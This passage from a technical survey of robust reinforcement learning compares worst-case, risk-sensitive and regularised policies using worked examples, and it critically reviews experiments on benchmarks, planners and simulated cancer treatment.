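The search found a policy with a cost about 8% above the optimum. This policy tolerates slightly more error than the LQG controller, but a control that is 1.1% too strong still makes the system unstable. Although the method is model-free in principle, Venkataraman and Seiler saved time by computing the rewards and gradients exactly from the equations instead of estimating them from simulated runs. Their experiment therefore shows the fragility caused by the objective, without the sampling errors that a real learning agent would add.

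To improve the margins, they multiplied the control by 1 + δ during training, with δ drawn uniformly between −b and b. They tried values of b from 0 to 0.4, with 20 repetitions each. Larger values of b increased the margins but also increased the cost in the unperturbed model, so the designer can use b to trade nominal performance for robustness.

Designing for more noise does not protect against δ. In Doyle's example, assuming larger disturbances shrinks the margins, as the formula for d implies. These disturbances move the state without changing the effect of the control, whereas δ changes the feedback loop.

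Training with a random δ optimises the mean over models rather than the worst case, but the two are closely related in this problem. An unstable loop has infinite cost, so a controller with a finite mean cost must stabilise the system for almost every δ in the range.

Venkataraman and Seiler also studied a simplified flexible aircraft, for which the optimal controller tolerates a control that is about 0.9% too strong. In 25 runs without perturbations, the search found policies with costs roughly 4% to 18% above the optimum, and these tolerated controls between 1.3% and 31% too strong. Policies with similar nominal costs can thus differ greatly in robustness, and an objective that measures only the nominal cost does not favour the robust ones. Perturbing the control in training again raised both the margins and the cost. Both systems are small, and Venkataraman and Seiler leave a theoretical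 explanation to future work.

### What carries over to finite discounted problems

In all these cases, a small error makes a large difference because either a cost function, a kernel or a policy changes abruptly between neighbouring states, or the effects of the error last forever or grow without limit. In a finite MDP with discounting, rewards are bounded and later ones count for less, so the simulation lemma applies even if the nominal policy is optimal only from the starting state.

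A fixed error can still cause a large regret. Suppose the chain fails with probability 0.002 per step and the safe process gives a reward of 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, the expected return is 83.5 for the chain and 50 for the safe process, so the nominal choice is right. At γ = 0.999, the returns are 334 and 500, so the nominal choice has a regret of 166, a sixth of the largest possible return. As γ approaches 1, the regret per step approaches the 0.5 of the average-reward problem.

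Unvisited states also matter in finite problems, but a designer can deal with them without giving up any nominal return or specifying an uncertainty set. Suppose the chain's second state has an action that leads straight back to the first. In the nominal model the chain never leaves the first state, so a policy that never uses this action is still optimal from the first state. At γ = 0.99 and a true failure probability of 0.001, this policy is worth 91.0. A policy that is optimal from both states uses the action and is worth 99.9.

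*Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) also covers wrong initial beliefs in problems with partial observation. An error of at most e in the cost per step adds 2e/(1 − γ)² to some of its bounds and 2e/(1 − γ) to others.

A wrong initial belief may correct itself. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review a condition under which the average error in the belief shrinks at every step by at least the factor

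α = D(1 + H).

D is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and H is the corresponding distance for observations. The initial belief must not rule out any state that is actually possible. If D is 0.4, α is at most 0.8 for any sensor, so the error falls by at least 20% per step on average. This reduction doesn't help when the sensor model stays wrong, as in the Tiger problem.

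A finite model of a continuous system can turn a small error in position into a large error in probability. If a designer divides the cart's track into cells one millimetre long, an error of one millimetre moves all the probability to the next cell, so the total variation distance is 1 and the simulation lemma gives no useful bound. The error does little harm on most of the track, where neighbouring cells have nearly the same value, but at the edge of the table it can send the cart to the floor.

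## Whether the definitions differ when the set of models is small

A designer who expects only a small model error can still use worst-case optimisation, with a small ball around the nominal model as the uncertainty set. We want to know whether the policy with the best worst case over this ball is what people mean by a policy that is robust to small model errors, so we first work out how a fixed policy's worst case depends on the ball's radius.

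### The worst case as a penalty

Let the uncertainty set contain every transition kernel whose next-state distributions are within total variation distance ρ of the nominal ones, with each state and action's distribution chosen separately. Assume that rewards depend only on the current state and action. For a fixed policy, let v₀ be the nominal value function and D the difference between the highest and lowest values of v₀.

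As in the proof of the simulation lemma, nature does the most harm at one step by moving a probability of ρ from the most valuable state to the least valuable one, which costs γρD. It can repeat the move at every step, and the discounted costs add up to

v₀(s) − (worst-case value of s) = γρD/(1 − γ).

The formula requires the nominal kernel to lead to the most valuable state with probability at least ρ after every state and action that the policy uses. Otherwise nature cannot move that much probability away from that state. Under this support condition the formula is exact, because every state's value falls by the same amount, which leaves D unchanged.

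For example, suppose the fast-running machine from the robust MDP example is repaired with probability 0.5 per step after a breakdown. At γ = 0.9, the nominal value is 7.53 for a working machine and 6.16 for a broken one, so D is 1.37. Each 0.01 of radius therefore lowers the worst-case value by 0.123. At a radius of 0.1, the formula and the robust Bellman equation both give a worst-case value of 6.30 for the working machine.

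If the support condition fails, the formula is only an upper bound on the loss. A machine without repairs has a D of 3.57, so the formula gives a loss of 0.32 for a radius of 0.01. The real loss is about 0.11, because nature can do no further harm once the machine has broken down. In general, the loss for small ρ is approximately

γρ · E[D(s₀, a₀) + γD(s₁, a₁) + γ²D(s₂, a₂) + …],

where D(s, a) is the highest value among the states that can follow s and a, minus the lowest value of any state. The expectation is taken in the nominal model.

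A Kullback-Leibler ball leads to a different penalty. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study problems with a single decision and show that, for a small radius κ, the worst-case expectation differs from the nominal one by about √(2κ) standard deviations. If we apply this at every step of an MDP, the loss is approximately

γ√(2κ) · E[SD(s₀, a₀) + γSD(s₁, a₁) + γ²SD(s₂, a₂) + …],

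where SD(s, a) is the standard deviation of v₀ at the next state. The square root appears because this divergence grows with the square of a small change in the probabilities.

A robust MDP with a small radius is therefore the nominal problem plus a penalty on sensitivity. Gotoh and colleagues call this worst-case sensitivity and treat it as a measure of robustness. They complain that researchers optimise robustness without measuring it, which makes it hard to tell which of two decisions is more robust.

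The answer depends on the measure of distance between models. Suppose one action is a coin toss for 1 or −1, and another usually gives 0 but gives 5 or −5 with probability 0.01 each. Both have a mean of 0. The range of outcomes is 2 for the coin toss and 10 for the other action, so a total variation ball penalises the other action five times as heavily. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.71 respectively, so a Kullback-Leibler ball penalises the coin toss more. Gotoh and colleagues warn that a worst-case solution can be less robust than the nominal one when judged by a different set.

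The penalty can also be the same for every reasonable decision. In an inventory problem with a Wasserstein ball, Gotoh and colleagues find that the sensitivity is the same for all order quantities between the lowest and highest recorded demand, so the nominal order is also worst-case-optimal over a large range of radii.

### A radius below which the policy does not change

In a finite MDP, a small enough penalty cannot change which policy is best, except by breaking ties. Only finitely many deterministic policies depend on the current state alone, and for an (s, a)-rectangular set at least one of them is worst-case-optimal. Let g be the gap between the optimal nominal return and the highest nominal return among such policies that are not optimal. Let B be the simulation lemma's bound on how much any policy's return can change within the radius ρ.

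If B is smaller than g, a nominal policy's worst-case return is above R*(P₀) − g. The policies that are not nominally optimal do not exceed that level even in the nominal model, so none of them can have a better worst case. Every worst-case-optimal deterministic policy is then also a nominal policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, this is guaranteed when

ρ < g(1 − γ)²/γ.

If several policies are nominally optimal, the penalty selects the least sensitive of them. For instance, on a mountain with a nominal slip probability of 1/15, the ledge and the path are both worth 7.33, and the path is the better choice for any positive radius.

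At the usual nominal probability of 0.05, the ledge loses 40 per unit of radius and the path loses 10, so the ledge's lead of 0.5 shrinks by 30 per unit and disappears at the earlier threshold of 1/60. The mountain club's margin of error was below this threshold with 10,000 crossings but not with 100. The general argument leaves out the path's losses, so it guarantees that the ledge stays ahead only up to a radius of 0.5/40 = 0.0125.

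The guarantee can be far more conservative than this. For the machine without repairs, the nominal value of gentle running is 0.113 higher than that of fast running, and the condition on g guarantees that gentle running stays worst-case-optimal up to a radius of 0.00125. The switch to fast running occurs at a radius of 0.022, or 0.019 when calculated with the approximate penalties.

Regret gives another threshold, the largest radius at which the nominal policy is optimal in every model in the ball and so has zero regret. Up to that radius, the policy must also be worst-case-optimal, but it can remain worst-case-optimal at larger radii. When the errors for the two ways of running the machine are independent, gentle running is worst-case-optimal up to a radius of 0.022, but above 0.0039 the ball contains models in which fast running is better, so gentle running has positive regret in them.

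So the two methods of choosing a policy agree when the ball is small enough, but the definitions of robustness still differ. At a radius of 0.01, the ledge is worst-case-optimal, but its degradation can reach 0.4. A client who tolerates a degradation of only 0.2 would call the path robust but not the ledge. The same conflict arises at any smaller radius ρ, for a tolerance between 10ρ and 40ρ. It arises because worst-case optimisation compares worst-case returns, and the ledge's higher starting value outweighs its greater sensitivity.

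The threshold depends on having finitely many actions. In the linear system with an assumed coefficient of 1.1, the worst-case-optimal controller was designed for 1.1 plus the radius, so it differs from the nominal controller at every positive radius. But the controller changes gradually with the radius, and the resulting performance loss in the nominal model grows only with the square of the radius.

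### High and low tolerance in average-reward problems

Even above the threshold, the nominal policy's worst case may be almost as good as the best any policy can achieve. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) show how close it is to that best when the designer maximises the long-run average reward. They consider (s, a)-rectangular total variation balls with radius at most σ and rewards between 0 and 1. They also assume that, for every stationary policy and every kernel in the set, the process ends up in the same group of states wherever it starts.

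Their scale is σH₀. To define H₀, let η be the optimal average reward in the nominal model. The average-reward version of the Bellman equation is

η + h(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + Σ P₀(s, a, s′)h(s′)],

where h(s) measures how much extra reward the agent collects in total by starting in s. Some starting states are better than others for a while, even though the long-run average is the same for all of them. H₀ is the smallest possible difference between the highest and lowest values of h, or 1 if that difference is below 1.

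A nominal policy that takes a maximising action in every state has a worst-case average reward of at least η − σH₀. No policy's worst-case average can exceed η, so this policy is within σH₀ of worst-case-optimal. The lower bound holds because, in any model within σ of the nominal one, the expected h of the next state is at most σH₀ lower than in the equation. Each step's expected reward plus expected change in h is therefore at least η − σH₀. Over a long run the average change in h tends to zero, so the average reward is also at least η − σH₀.

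The proof needs a policy that acts well even in states the nominal model eventually stops visiting.

If the earlier two-state chain has a probability of 0.1 per step of returning from the second state, each visit to that state loses 10 steps of reward on average. H₀ is therefore 10, and a radius of 0.001 lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. If the return probability is 0.002, H₀ is 500 and the same radius can halve the average reward. In both cases, the worst model in the ball causes a loss of exactly σH₀.

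Yang and colleagues use this scale to separate two regimes. If the designer accepts a shortfall ε that is large compared with σH₀, tolerance is high and a suitable nominal policy is good enough. If ε is small compared with σH₀, tolerance is low and the nominal policy may still be good enough, but this is not guaranteed.

The regimes also differ in how much data a designer needs. Let Hσ be the worst-case counterpart of H₀. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of samples for each state and action is min(H₀, Hσ)/ε² when tolerance is high, and

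[min(H₀, Hσ) + σHσ²]/ε²

when it is low. Yang and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better over all problems with given limits on H₀ and Hσ. If both spans equal H, the second figure is 1 + σH times the first, so worst-case optimisation takes little extra data as long as σH is small. But Hσ can also be much larger than H₀, because neither span limits the other.

### Exponential utility

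Some equivalences between worst-case optimisation and other methods hold at any radius. The exponential criterion, introduced earlier as J = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)], describes a risk-averse agent when β is negative. It is equivalent to a worst case with a penalty, since for negative β

J = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + D(Q‖P)/|β| },

where P is the nominal distribution over trajectories and Q ranges over all alternatives. Nature may choose any distribution but pays a price for its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal one. Takayuki Osogami established the connection for MDPs in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012).

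For small β, Noorani and colleagues give the approximation

J ≈ E[R] − (|β|/2) · Var[R].

On the mountain, it predicts that the walker switches from the ledge to the path at |β| = 0.014, while under the exact criterion the walker switches at about 0.012.

This form has no fixed uncertainty set. Nature's best choice multiplies the probability of each trajectory by a factor proportional to exp(−|β|R), so it changes the model more when the possible returns differ more. At β = −0.1, the implied chance of a slip is 0.74 on the ledge and 0.125 on the path. The walker knows that the ice is the same on both routes, and so would probably not choose a set of models with such different limits on the chance of a slip.

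The penalty also applies to whole trajectories, so nature can concentrate its changes on the steps where they do the most harm and adapt them to the history. A designer might want this for a disturbance that occurs at critical moments, but not for a fixed error in a robot's modelled mass.

*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) extends the connection to a wider class of risk measures and recommends penalties when no explicit uncertainty set is available. *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (2023) shows that, for a given starting distribution and a ball of any radius, some penalty weight gives the same optimal value. But that weight depends on the problem, so a designer who has estimated a radius cannot work out the weight from the radius alone.

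### Regularised policies

Regularisation means subtracting a penalty from the objective, often one that discourages the policy from relying too heavily on a single action. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that subtracting such a penalty is equivalent to worst-case optimisation over uncertain rewards. If the reward errors for the actions in a state form a vector of length at most α, the worst case lowers the expected reward in that state by α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. This length is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and 1/√2 if it chooses between two actions with equal probability.

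Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.9. For α up to 0.1, the worst-case-optimal policy always takes the first action, so the policy again does not change below a threshold. At α = 0.2, it takes the first action about 69% of the time. A designer might well choose this set, for example because several measured rewards are slightly inaccurate.

Errors in transitions add a second penalty, which depends on the value function as well as the policy. For a radius α′, it is γα′‖v‖‖π‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of the value vector. Derman and colleagues conclude that ordinary policy regularisation covers uncertain rewards but not uncertain transitions. Using both penalties avoids the inner minimisation of a robust MDP. On a 25-square grid, the penalties and explicit minimisation gave the same results, but evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalties and 54.8 seconds with explicit minimisation.

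Unusually, the set behind this second penalty does not require the altered probabilities to add up to 1. If all values are positive, the worst case removes probability from every state, as if the process might stop. Adding 1 to every reward then increases the penalty, but does not change the spread D in the total variation formula. The method also works only for small sets. With 25 states and γ = 0.9, one of its conditions requires the transition radius to be below about 0.022.

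Entropy regularisation, a common technique in reinforcement learning, adds the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), to the reward in each state. Derman and colleagues also derive a set of rewards for this method, in which the reward for each action exceeds the nominal reward (the one the designer assumed) by at least ln(1/π(a)), with no upper limit. If the policy takes an action 1% of the time, every reward in the set for that action is at least 4.6 above the nominal one.

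This set is a poor choice for representing errors in the rewards, because it changes with the policy under evaluation, contains no rewards below the nominal ones, and excludes the nominal rewards if the policy randomises. It also has no threshold, since any positive entropy weight leads to some randomisation. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, a policy with an entropy weight of 0.02 still takes the worse action 0.7% of the time.

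In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine (2021) argue that entropy regularisation protects against errors in both rewards and transitions. Derman and colleagues object that the analysis treats the two kinds of error separately, and that the relation between entropy regularisation and robustness to transition errors is weak and limited to particular sets of models.

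On the mountain, a walker with an entropy weight of 1 takes the ledge with probability 0.57, the path with 0.35 and the road with 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the routes' nominal values of 8, 7.5 and 6, so they would not change if a slip on the ledge were far worse and the reward for not slipping were raised to keep the average at 8. The mixture is worth 7.67 in the nominal model and loses 26 per unit of error. A mixture of the ledge and the path with the same nominal value loses 20.

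Noorani and colleagues connect entropy regularisation to the exponential criterion with a positive β, under simplifying assumptions about the reference distribution. When β is positive, the agent seeks risk and the minimum over Q becomes a maximum. Entropy regularisation therefore has both a pessimistic and an optimistic interpretation, so a method with a worst-case formula is not necessarily cautious.

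Other regularisers come from bounds rather than equivalences. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that receive slightly false observations. They show that several existing penalties, some combined with a penalty on changes in the policy's actions, limit the gap between nominal and worst-case return. In one of these bounds, the gap is at most

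2r_max/(1 − γ)²

times the average total variation distance between the policy's action distributions with true and false observations, where r_max is the largest absolute reward. At γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, this factor is 20,000, although no two returns can differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only when the average distance is below 0.01. A policy can violate that condition and still be robust, for instance because the actions it switches between are equally good.

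### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, described earlier as an average over the worst models, can also average over the worst outcomes within a single known model, where it measures aversion to chance. For the worst fraction α of outcomes, it equals the lowest expected return over all distributions that give each outcome at most 1/α times its probability under the model. Gotoh and colleagues state the corresponding formula for costs.

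At α = 0.1, the chance of a slip can therefore rise tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5. The ledge is then worth −10, the path 3 and the road 6. This set could suit a designer who believes every probability might be wrong by the same factor. It describes statistical errors less well, because the proportional error in an estimated probability is usually larger for rare events than for common ones.

In problems with many steps, the limit of 1/α applies to the probability of the whole trajectory. At α = 0.01, for example, nature could multiply the probability of one transition by 100, or of two transitions by 10 each. The changes it can make at one step therefore depend on those it has already made, so the set is not rectangular.

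In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved this equivalence for MDPs and proposed a dynamic program that adds the current risk level to the state. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this kind of program can return a suboptimal policy, however finely it divides the risk levels, because it relies on exchanging a maximum and a minimum, which is not always valid. This error affects the search for the best policy, but the worst-case formula for a fixed policy still holds.

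### What the equivalences leave distinct

An equivalence between two problems lets a designer solve one with an algorithm written for the other. When a risk-averse objective is equivalent to a robust one, its value is also a lower bound on the expected return under every model in the implied set. Whether that bound is useful depends on whether the set contains the true model, which is a fact about the environment and cannot be inferred from the designer's attitude to risk.

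Suppose the walker wrongly believes that slips are impossible. The ledge appears to give 10 with certainty, so its exponential criterion and its conditional value at risk are both 10 at any level of risk aversion. The implied sets contain no model with a slip, and the walker takes the ledge. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 does contain such models. The worst-case value over this ball is 6 for the ledge and 7 for the path, so the walker takes the path.

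New data also affects the methods differently. A walker who is uncertain about the ice should shrink the uncertainty set as records accumulate, and will take the ledge if the estimate stays near 0.05. A walker who simply dislikes the chance of a bad fall has no reason to change β, and may still prefer the path after a million recorded crossings.

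## What experiments show about robust and nominal policies

One can compute the walker's best route exactly for every criterion. Most experiments instead train neural networks by trial and error, which rarely produces an optimal policy for the training model. A robust training method can therefore outperform a nominal one either by guarding against model errors or by finding better policies in every environment, including the unperturbed one.

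### The usual test

Researchers usually train an agent in one simulated environment, freeze its policy, and run it in copies of that environment with one parameter changed, such as a robot's mass or the friction of the floor. They average the return over several episodes at each setting. They repeat the training from different seeds (starting values of the random number generator) because two runs of the same method can produce quite different policies. This gives a curve of return against the size of the change, which most papers summarise by its mean, lowest point or slope.

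Which of the three routes looks most robust depends on how the results are summarised. Suppose someone tests them at slip probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.1. The ledge has the highest mean return, which is the expected return if all tested settings are equally likely. The path has the highest minimum return, which is the worst-case criterion. The road has the flattest slope, which means its return degrades least as slips become more likely. The ledge would also have the smallest maximum regret, but few papers report regret because computing it requires finding the best policy for every setting. Two papers with the same curves could therefore recommend different methods as the most robust.

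The lowest point of such a curve is also milder than the worst case of a robust MDP, because the test covers only the settings on the grid. A rectangular uncertainty set would include models in which the mass is wrong in one state and the friction in another, which a test that varies only a robot's mass leaves out.

Gu and colleagues distinguish tests in which the disturbance is present only after training from tests in which it is present during training too. Only the first kind shows what happens when the designer's model is wrong, because in the second kind the agent can adapt to the disturbance as it learns. When Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations and actions of a simulated running robot, the return of two standard learning algorithms fell quickly, and fell further when the noise had been absent from training. Their tests with altered gravity, wind and body shape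 are of the second kind and include no ordinary agent for comparison, so they provide little evidence about whether nominal policies are fragile.

### Early results

In 2019, Mankowitz and colleagues compared ordinary, soft-robust and robust agents in nine simulated control tasks. The robust agent used the lowest of its return estimates for three variants of the robot, while the soft-robust agent used the average. Both usually outperformed the ordinary agent in variants kept out of training. This was good evidence that preparing for several models helps, but much of the benefit did not depend on preparing for the worst one, since the soft-robust agent also did well.

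In the same year, Tessler and colleagues let an adversary interfere with the agent's actions during training. The resulting policies performed better when the robot was changed, and in many tasks they also got more reward when nothing had changed. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as a regulariser, which keeps the network from relying on accidental features of its training.

The second finding complicates the comparison between robust and nominal policies. By definition, a nominal policy earns as much reward in the nominal model as any policy can. If the agent trained with an adversary earned more there, the ordinary agent had not found a nominal policy, and its weakness under perturbation may have come from poor training. Gu and colleagues saw something similar in a walking task with safety limits, where one algorithm performed better when trained with disturbances than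 without them.

### A benchmark of fourteen robust methods

*RobustRLlib* compares fourteen robust methods with six standard ones under 220 perturbations, with five seeds for each method and 20 episodes for each perturbation. Most agents train in the unperturbed task, although some robust methods deliberately vary it. The perturbations fall into four levels of severity. For three simulated walking and running robots, the first level multiplies gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the fourth by 0.6 or 1.4. For a robot arm, however, even the first level includes a reduction of motor strength to 40%.

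Scores are scaled so that 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of a good reference policy. On average, the robust methods lead the standard methods by 10.3 points at the first level and 5.1 at the fourth. They are better at every level, but their average falls by about 5 points more between the first level and the last. The robust group is therefore more robust if judged by the mean or the lowest value, but less robust if judged by the slope.

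Part of the robust methods' lead also comes from their underlying learning algorithms. Many robust methods add a component to an existing algorithm, and some of those algorithms are better than the average standard method. *RobustRLlib* separates the effect of the added component from that of the base algorithm by also comparing each robust method with its base algorithm, where the benchmark includes it.

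| Type of robust method | Gain over all standard methods | Gain over its own base algorithm | 95% interval for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied or disturbed simulator | 9.6 | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Changed learning rule, learning online | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Changed learning rule, fixed data | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Altered or reweighted data | 7.6 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| Generated future trajectories | 9.8 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

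The first two rows are the best evidence here that robust training helps. In the last two rows, the intervals include zero, so nearly all of the apparent advantage may come from the base algorithm. The method closest to a robust MDP, which minimises over a total variation set at each update, has no matching base algorithm in the benchmark and is not in the second comparison. The scores also leave out the unperturbed setting, so they do not show how much return a robust policy gives up when the model is right.

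The first row combines training against an adversary with **domain randomisation**, in which the simulator draws new physical parameters at random for each episode. In separate tests on a one-legged hopping robot, a domain-randomised agent did best when the dynamics changed. It had trained with motor strengths between 0.9 and 1.1 times the nominal value, but its advantage extended somewhat beyond that range, to several tests that reduced motor strength to 0.8 or varied it between 0.8 and 1.2. An agent trained against false observations did best when the tests disturbed observations or actions.

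That does not show whether random variation is better than an adversary. The randomised agent used soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, and algorithms of this type generally scored higher on the walking robots. The agents trained against an adversary's pushes used different base algorithms. Those pushes were also forces on the robots' bodies, which are a different kind of error from wrong gravity or motor strength.

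Performance curves can also hide a failure that the reward does not measure. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer under conditions beyond those in training. A domain-randomised agent opened it as reliably as the best method, at 99.6%. But it exceeded the permitted strain on its joints in every episode, whereas a method that also penalised this strain stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes. Both had trained with random variation, so the difference came from the objective.

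### Adding pessimism after training

An alternative is to leave the training alone and make the agent pessimistic when it acts. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an agent that has learned a model of its environment as well as a policy. At every step of the real task, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It uses the learned model to simulate several possible sequences of actions, starting from those its policy recommends.
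2. After each simulated step, it shifts the predicted state in the direction that lowers its estimated value most, up to a fixed distance.
3. It stops a simulation early if several versions of the learned model disagree too much about what comes next.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

Herremans and colleagues changed the torso mass and friction of a hopping robot, and the damping and motor gearing of a two-jointed arm. The method lost less return under these changes than the unmodified agent did. They also tested the planning without the pessimism of step 2. For the hopper, planning alone often did not help, so the pessimism was responsible for the improvement. For the arm, planning alone accounted for a significant part of the improvement. Without this test, readers would have attributed all of it to robustness.

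The pessimism differs slightly from that of a robust MDP, because step 2 minimises the value that the agent learned in the unperturbed environment, while a robust MDP minimises the value expected with an adversary present in all later steps. The radius in step 2 also limits errors in predicted positions and speeds, while the tests change physical parameters. A heavier torso shifts the next state by different amounts in different postures, so the radius alone does not show whether a test lies inside the uncertainty set. Herremans and colleagues did not try random shifts of the same size, so their experiments cannot show whether the direction of the shifts matters.

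The method is also slow. With 20-step plans, each decision takes about 0.09 seconds on a fast graphics processor, while the simulated hopper acts every 0.008 seconds. The main experiments used 40-step plans.

### When the planner misses its own optimum

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) studies planning in problems with a single adjustable probability. It modifies Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible continuations. The robust version replaces the average over next states with the lowest average under any probabilities within a radius of 0.5 of the estimated ones. The researchers ran each experiment with 100 seeds, many more than usual.

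In the gambler's problem, a player bets repeatedly on a coin and tries to reach a target sum before going broke. Each planner assumes a winning probability of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, then plays with a coin that has a different probability. Dam and colleagues found that the robust planners succeeded more consistently than the ordinary planner. They explain that the ordinary planner stakes everything on one large bet if it assumes a probability of at least 0.5, while the robust planners make several smaller bets.

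A single large bet is not the best policy even in the model that the ordinary planner assumes. Suppose the player starts with half the target, wins each bet with probability 0.6, and receives a reward of 1 on reaching the target, with a discount factor of 0.99. Betting everything at once succeeds with probability 0.6 and has a value of 0.59. Betting a tenth of the target each time succeeds with probability 0.88 and has a value of 0.74. The ordinary planner failed to find the nominal policy, so its results do not show how robust that policy is.

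Smaller bets also don't protect the player if the coin is worse than expected. At a winning probability of 0.4, one large bet still succeeds 40% of the time, while bets of a tenth succeed only 12%. Under the usual rules, which allow any stake up to the player's capital, no strategy from this starting point succeeds more than 40% of the time. Dam and colleagues' explanation therefore cannot account for an advantage on unfavourable coins unless they used different rules or a different starting capital.

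The second problem, Frozen Lake, is a grid with holes in the ice, where a move fails with some probability. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for planners that assumed a failure probability of 0.3.

| Planner | Actual probability 0.1 | 0.3, as assumed | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Robust, total variation | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Robust, chi-squared distance | 55 | 35 | 18 |
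| Robust, Wasserstein distance | 58 | 32 | 20 |

Two of the robust planners succeed more than three times as often as the ordinary one even when the assumed model is exactly right. Discounting may explain a little of this, because the planners maximise discounted return and the table shows how often they succeed. But a gap this large mostly indicates that the ordinary planner is far from optimal in its own model. The gap also doesn't consistently widen when the model is wrong. These two planners succeed nearly four times as often as the ordinary one when the actual probability is 0.1, but less than three times as often when it is 0.5.

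The actual and assumed probabilities never differ by more than 0.4, so all the test shifts lie within the total variation radius of 0.5. But that radius lets the imagined adversary redirect half of all transitions, which is far more than a small error, and the total variation version improves on the ordinary planner by only one to three percentage points. Dam and colleagues did not include a planner that averages over randomly drawn probabilities.

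In the RiverSwim tests by Ruan and colleagues, by contrast, the nominal and worst-case-optimal policies had nearly the same median return. This is only one case, but it shows that exact solutions to the two problems need not have the large gaps found in experiments with learned or approximate policies.

### Treatment plans for simulated patients

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies robust training to prostate cancer treatment. Continuous treatment kills the drug-sensitive cancer cells and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug so that some sensitive cells survive and hold the resistant ones back. Each month, a policy decides whether to treat, based on the history of the blood marker prostate-specific antigen (PSA). The return is the number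 of months before the tumour grows to 20% above its original size, up to a limit of 65.

In simulations of 1,000 patients, using a model fitted to the records of 32 real patients, continuous treatment gives an average of 15.8 months. A rule from a clinical trial, which pauses treatment when PSA falls by half and resumes it when PSA returns to its original level, gives 29.6 months. The nominal policy, which was trained in the fitted model, gives 50.4 months. None of the learned policies has been used to treat a real patient.

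Two of the model's parameters, how strongly sensitive cells suppress resistant ones and how fast both kinds grow, are especially uncertain. Xie and colleagues created 32 alternative models by drawing pairs of multipliers for these parameters, mostly near 1. In each month of training, an adversary picks the model with probability ρ, and otherwise the model is chosen at random. Xie and colleagues trained robust policies with ρ, the radius of the uncertainty set, at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5.

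| Test | Nominal policy, months | Robust policies, months |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 50.4 | 48.1 to 48.8 |
| Random model each month, no adversary | 45.7 | 53.1 to 53.5 |
| Adversary picks in a quarter of months | 39.1 | 46.6 (trained at ρ = 0.25) |
| Adversary picks every month | 17.5 | 25.1 (trained at ρ = 0.5) |

Robust training lost 1.6 to 2.2 months in the fitted model, or 3% to 4%. When Xie and colleagues tested each robust policy at the radius used in its training, it gained 7.0 to 8.7 months over the nominal policy. The robust policies also did better at every radius in 32 new models drawn from the same distribution, so they had not just adapted to the models used in training. The test with an adversary in every month went beyond all three training radii. Of the work discussed here, this is the clearest case of a large gain for a small nominal loss.

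Whether the adversary produced the gain is much less clear. The robust policies gain 7.3 to 7.7 months in tests without an adversary, about as much as in tests with one. Even during training at ρ = 0.1, the computer picked the model at random in 90% of months. The set is also centred on an equal mixture of the 32 alternatives, not on the fitted model. The natural comparison is therefore a policy trained on random choices alone, at ρ = 0, which is not one of the three training radii. The adversary may still have helped in the harshest tests, since the policy trained at ρ = 0.5 did best when the adversary picked the model in at least half of the months.

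Xie and colleagues trained another policy with random errors of up to about 20% in the PSA readings. These errors reduced the nominal policy's result to 33.0 months, while the policy trained with them achieved 44.5. With exact readings, the policy trained with errors achieved 45.9 months, 4.4 fewer than the nominal policy. Random perturbation therefore helped against faulty measurements, but the experiment did not test faulty dynamics or include an adversary for comparison.

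### Random perturbation or an adversary

The missing comparison can be calculated exactly for the linear system with one state variable and cost x² + u². Suppose the designer estimates the coefficient a as 1.1 and believes the error is at most r. The nominal controller is designed for a = 1.1, and the worst-case-optimal controller for a = 1.1 + r. A third controller minimises the average cost over all values of a from 1.1 − r to 1.1 + r, as training on randomly drawn values would with unlimited computing time. The table compares the other two with the nominal controller, whose average cost is 1.774 if the estimate is right.

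| Radius r | Worst-case design: extra cost if a = 1.1 | Worst-case design: saving if a = 1.1 + r | Random design: extra cost if a = 1.1 | Random design: saving if a = 1.1 + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.099 | 0.167 | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| 0.4 | 0.408 | 1.460 | 0.029 | 0.882 |

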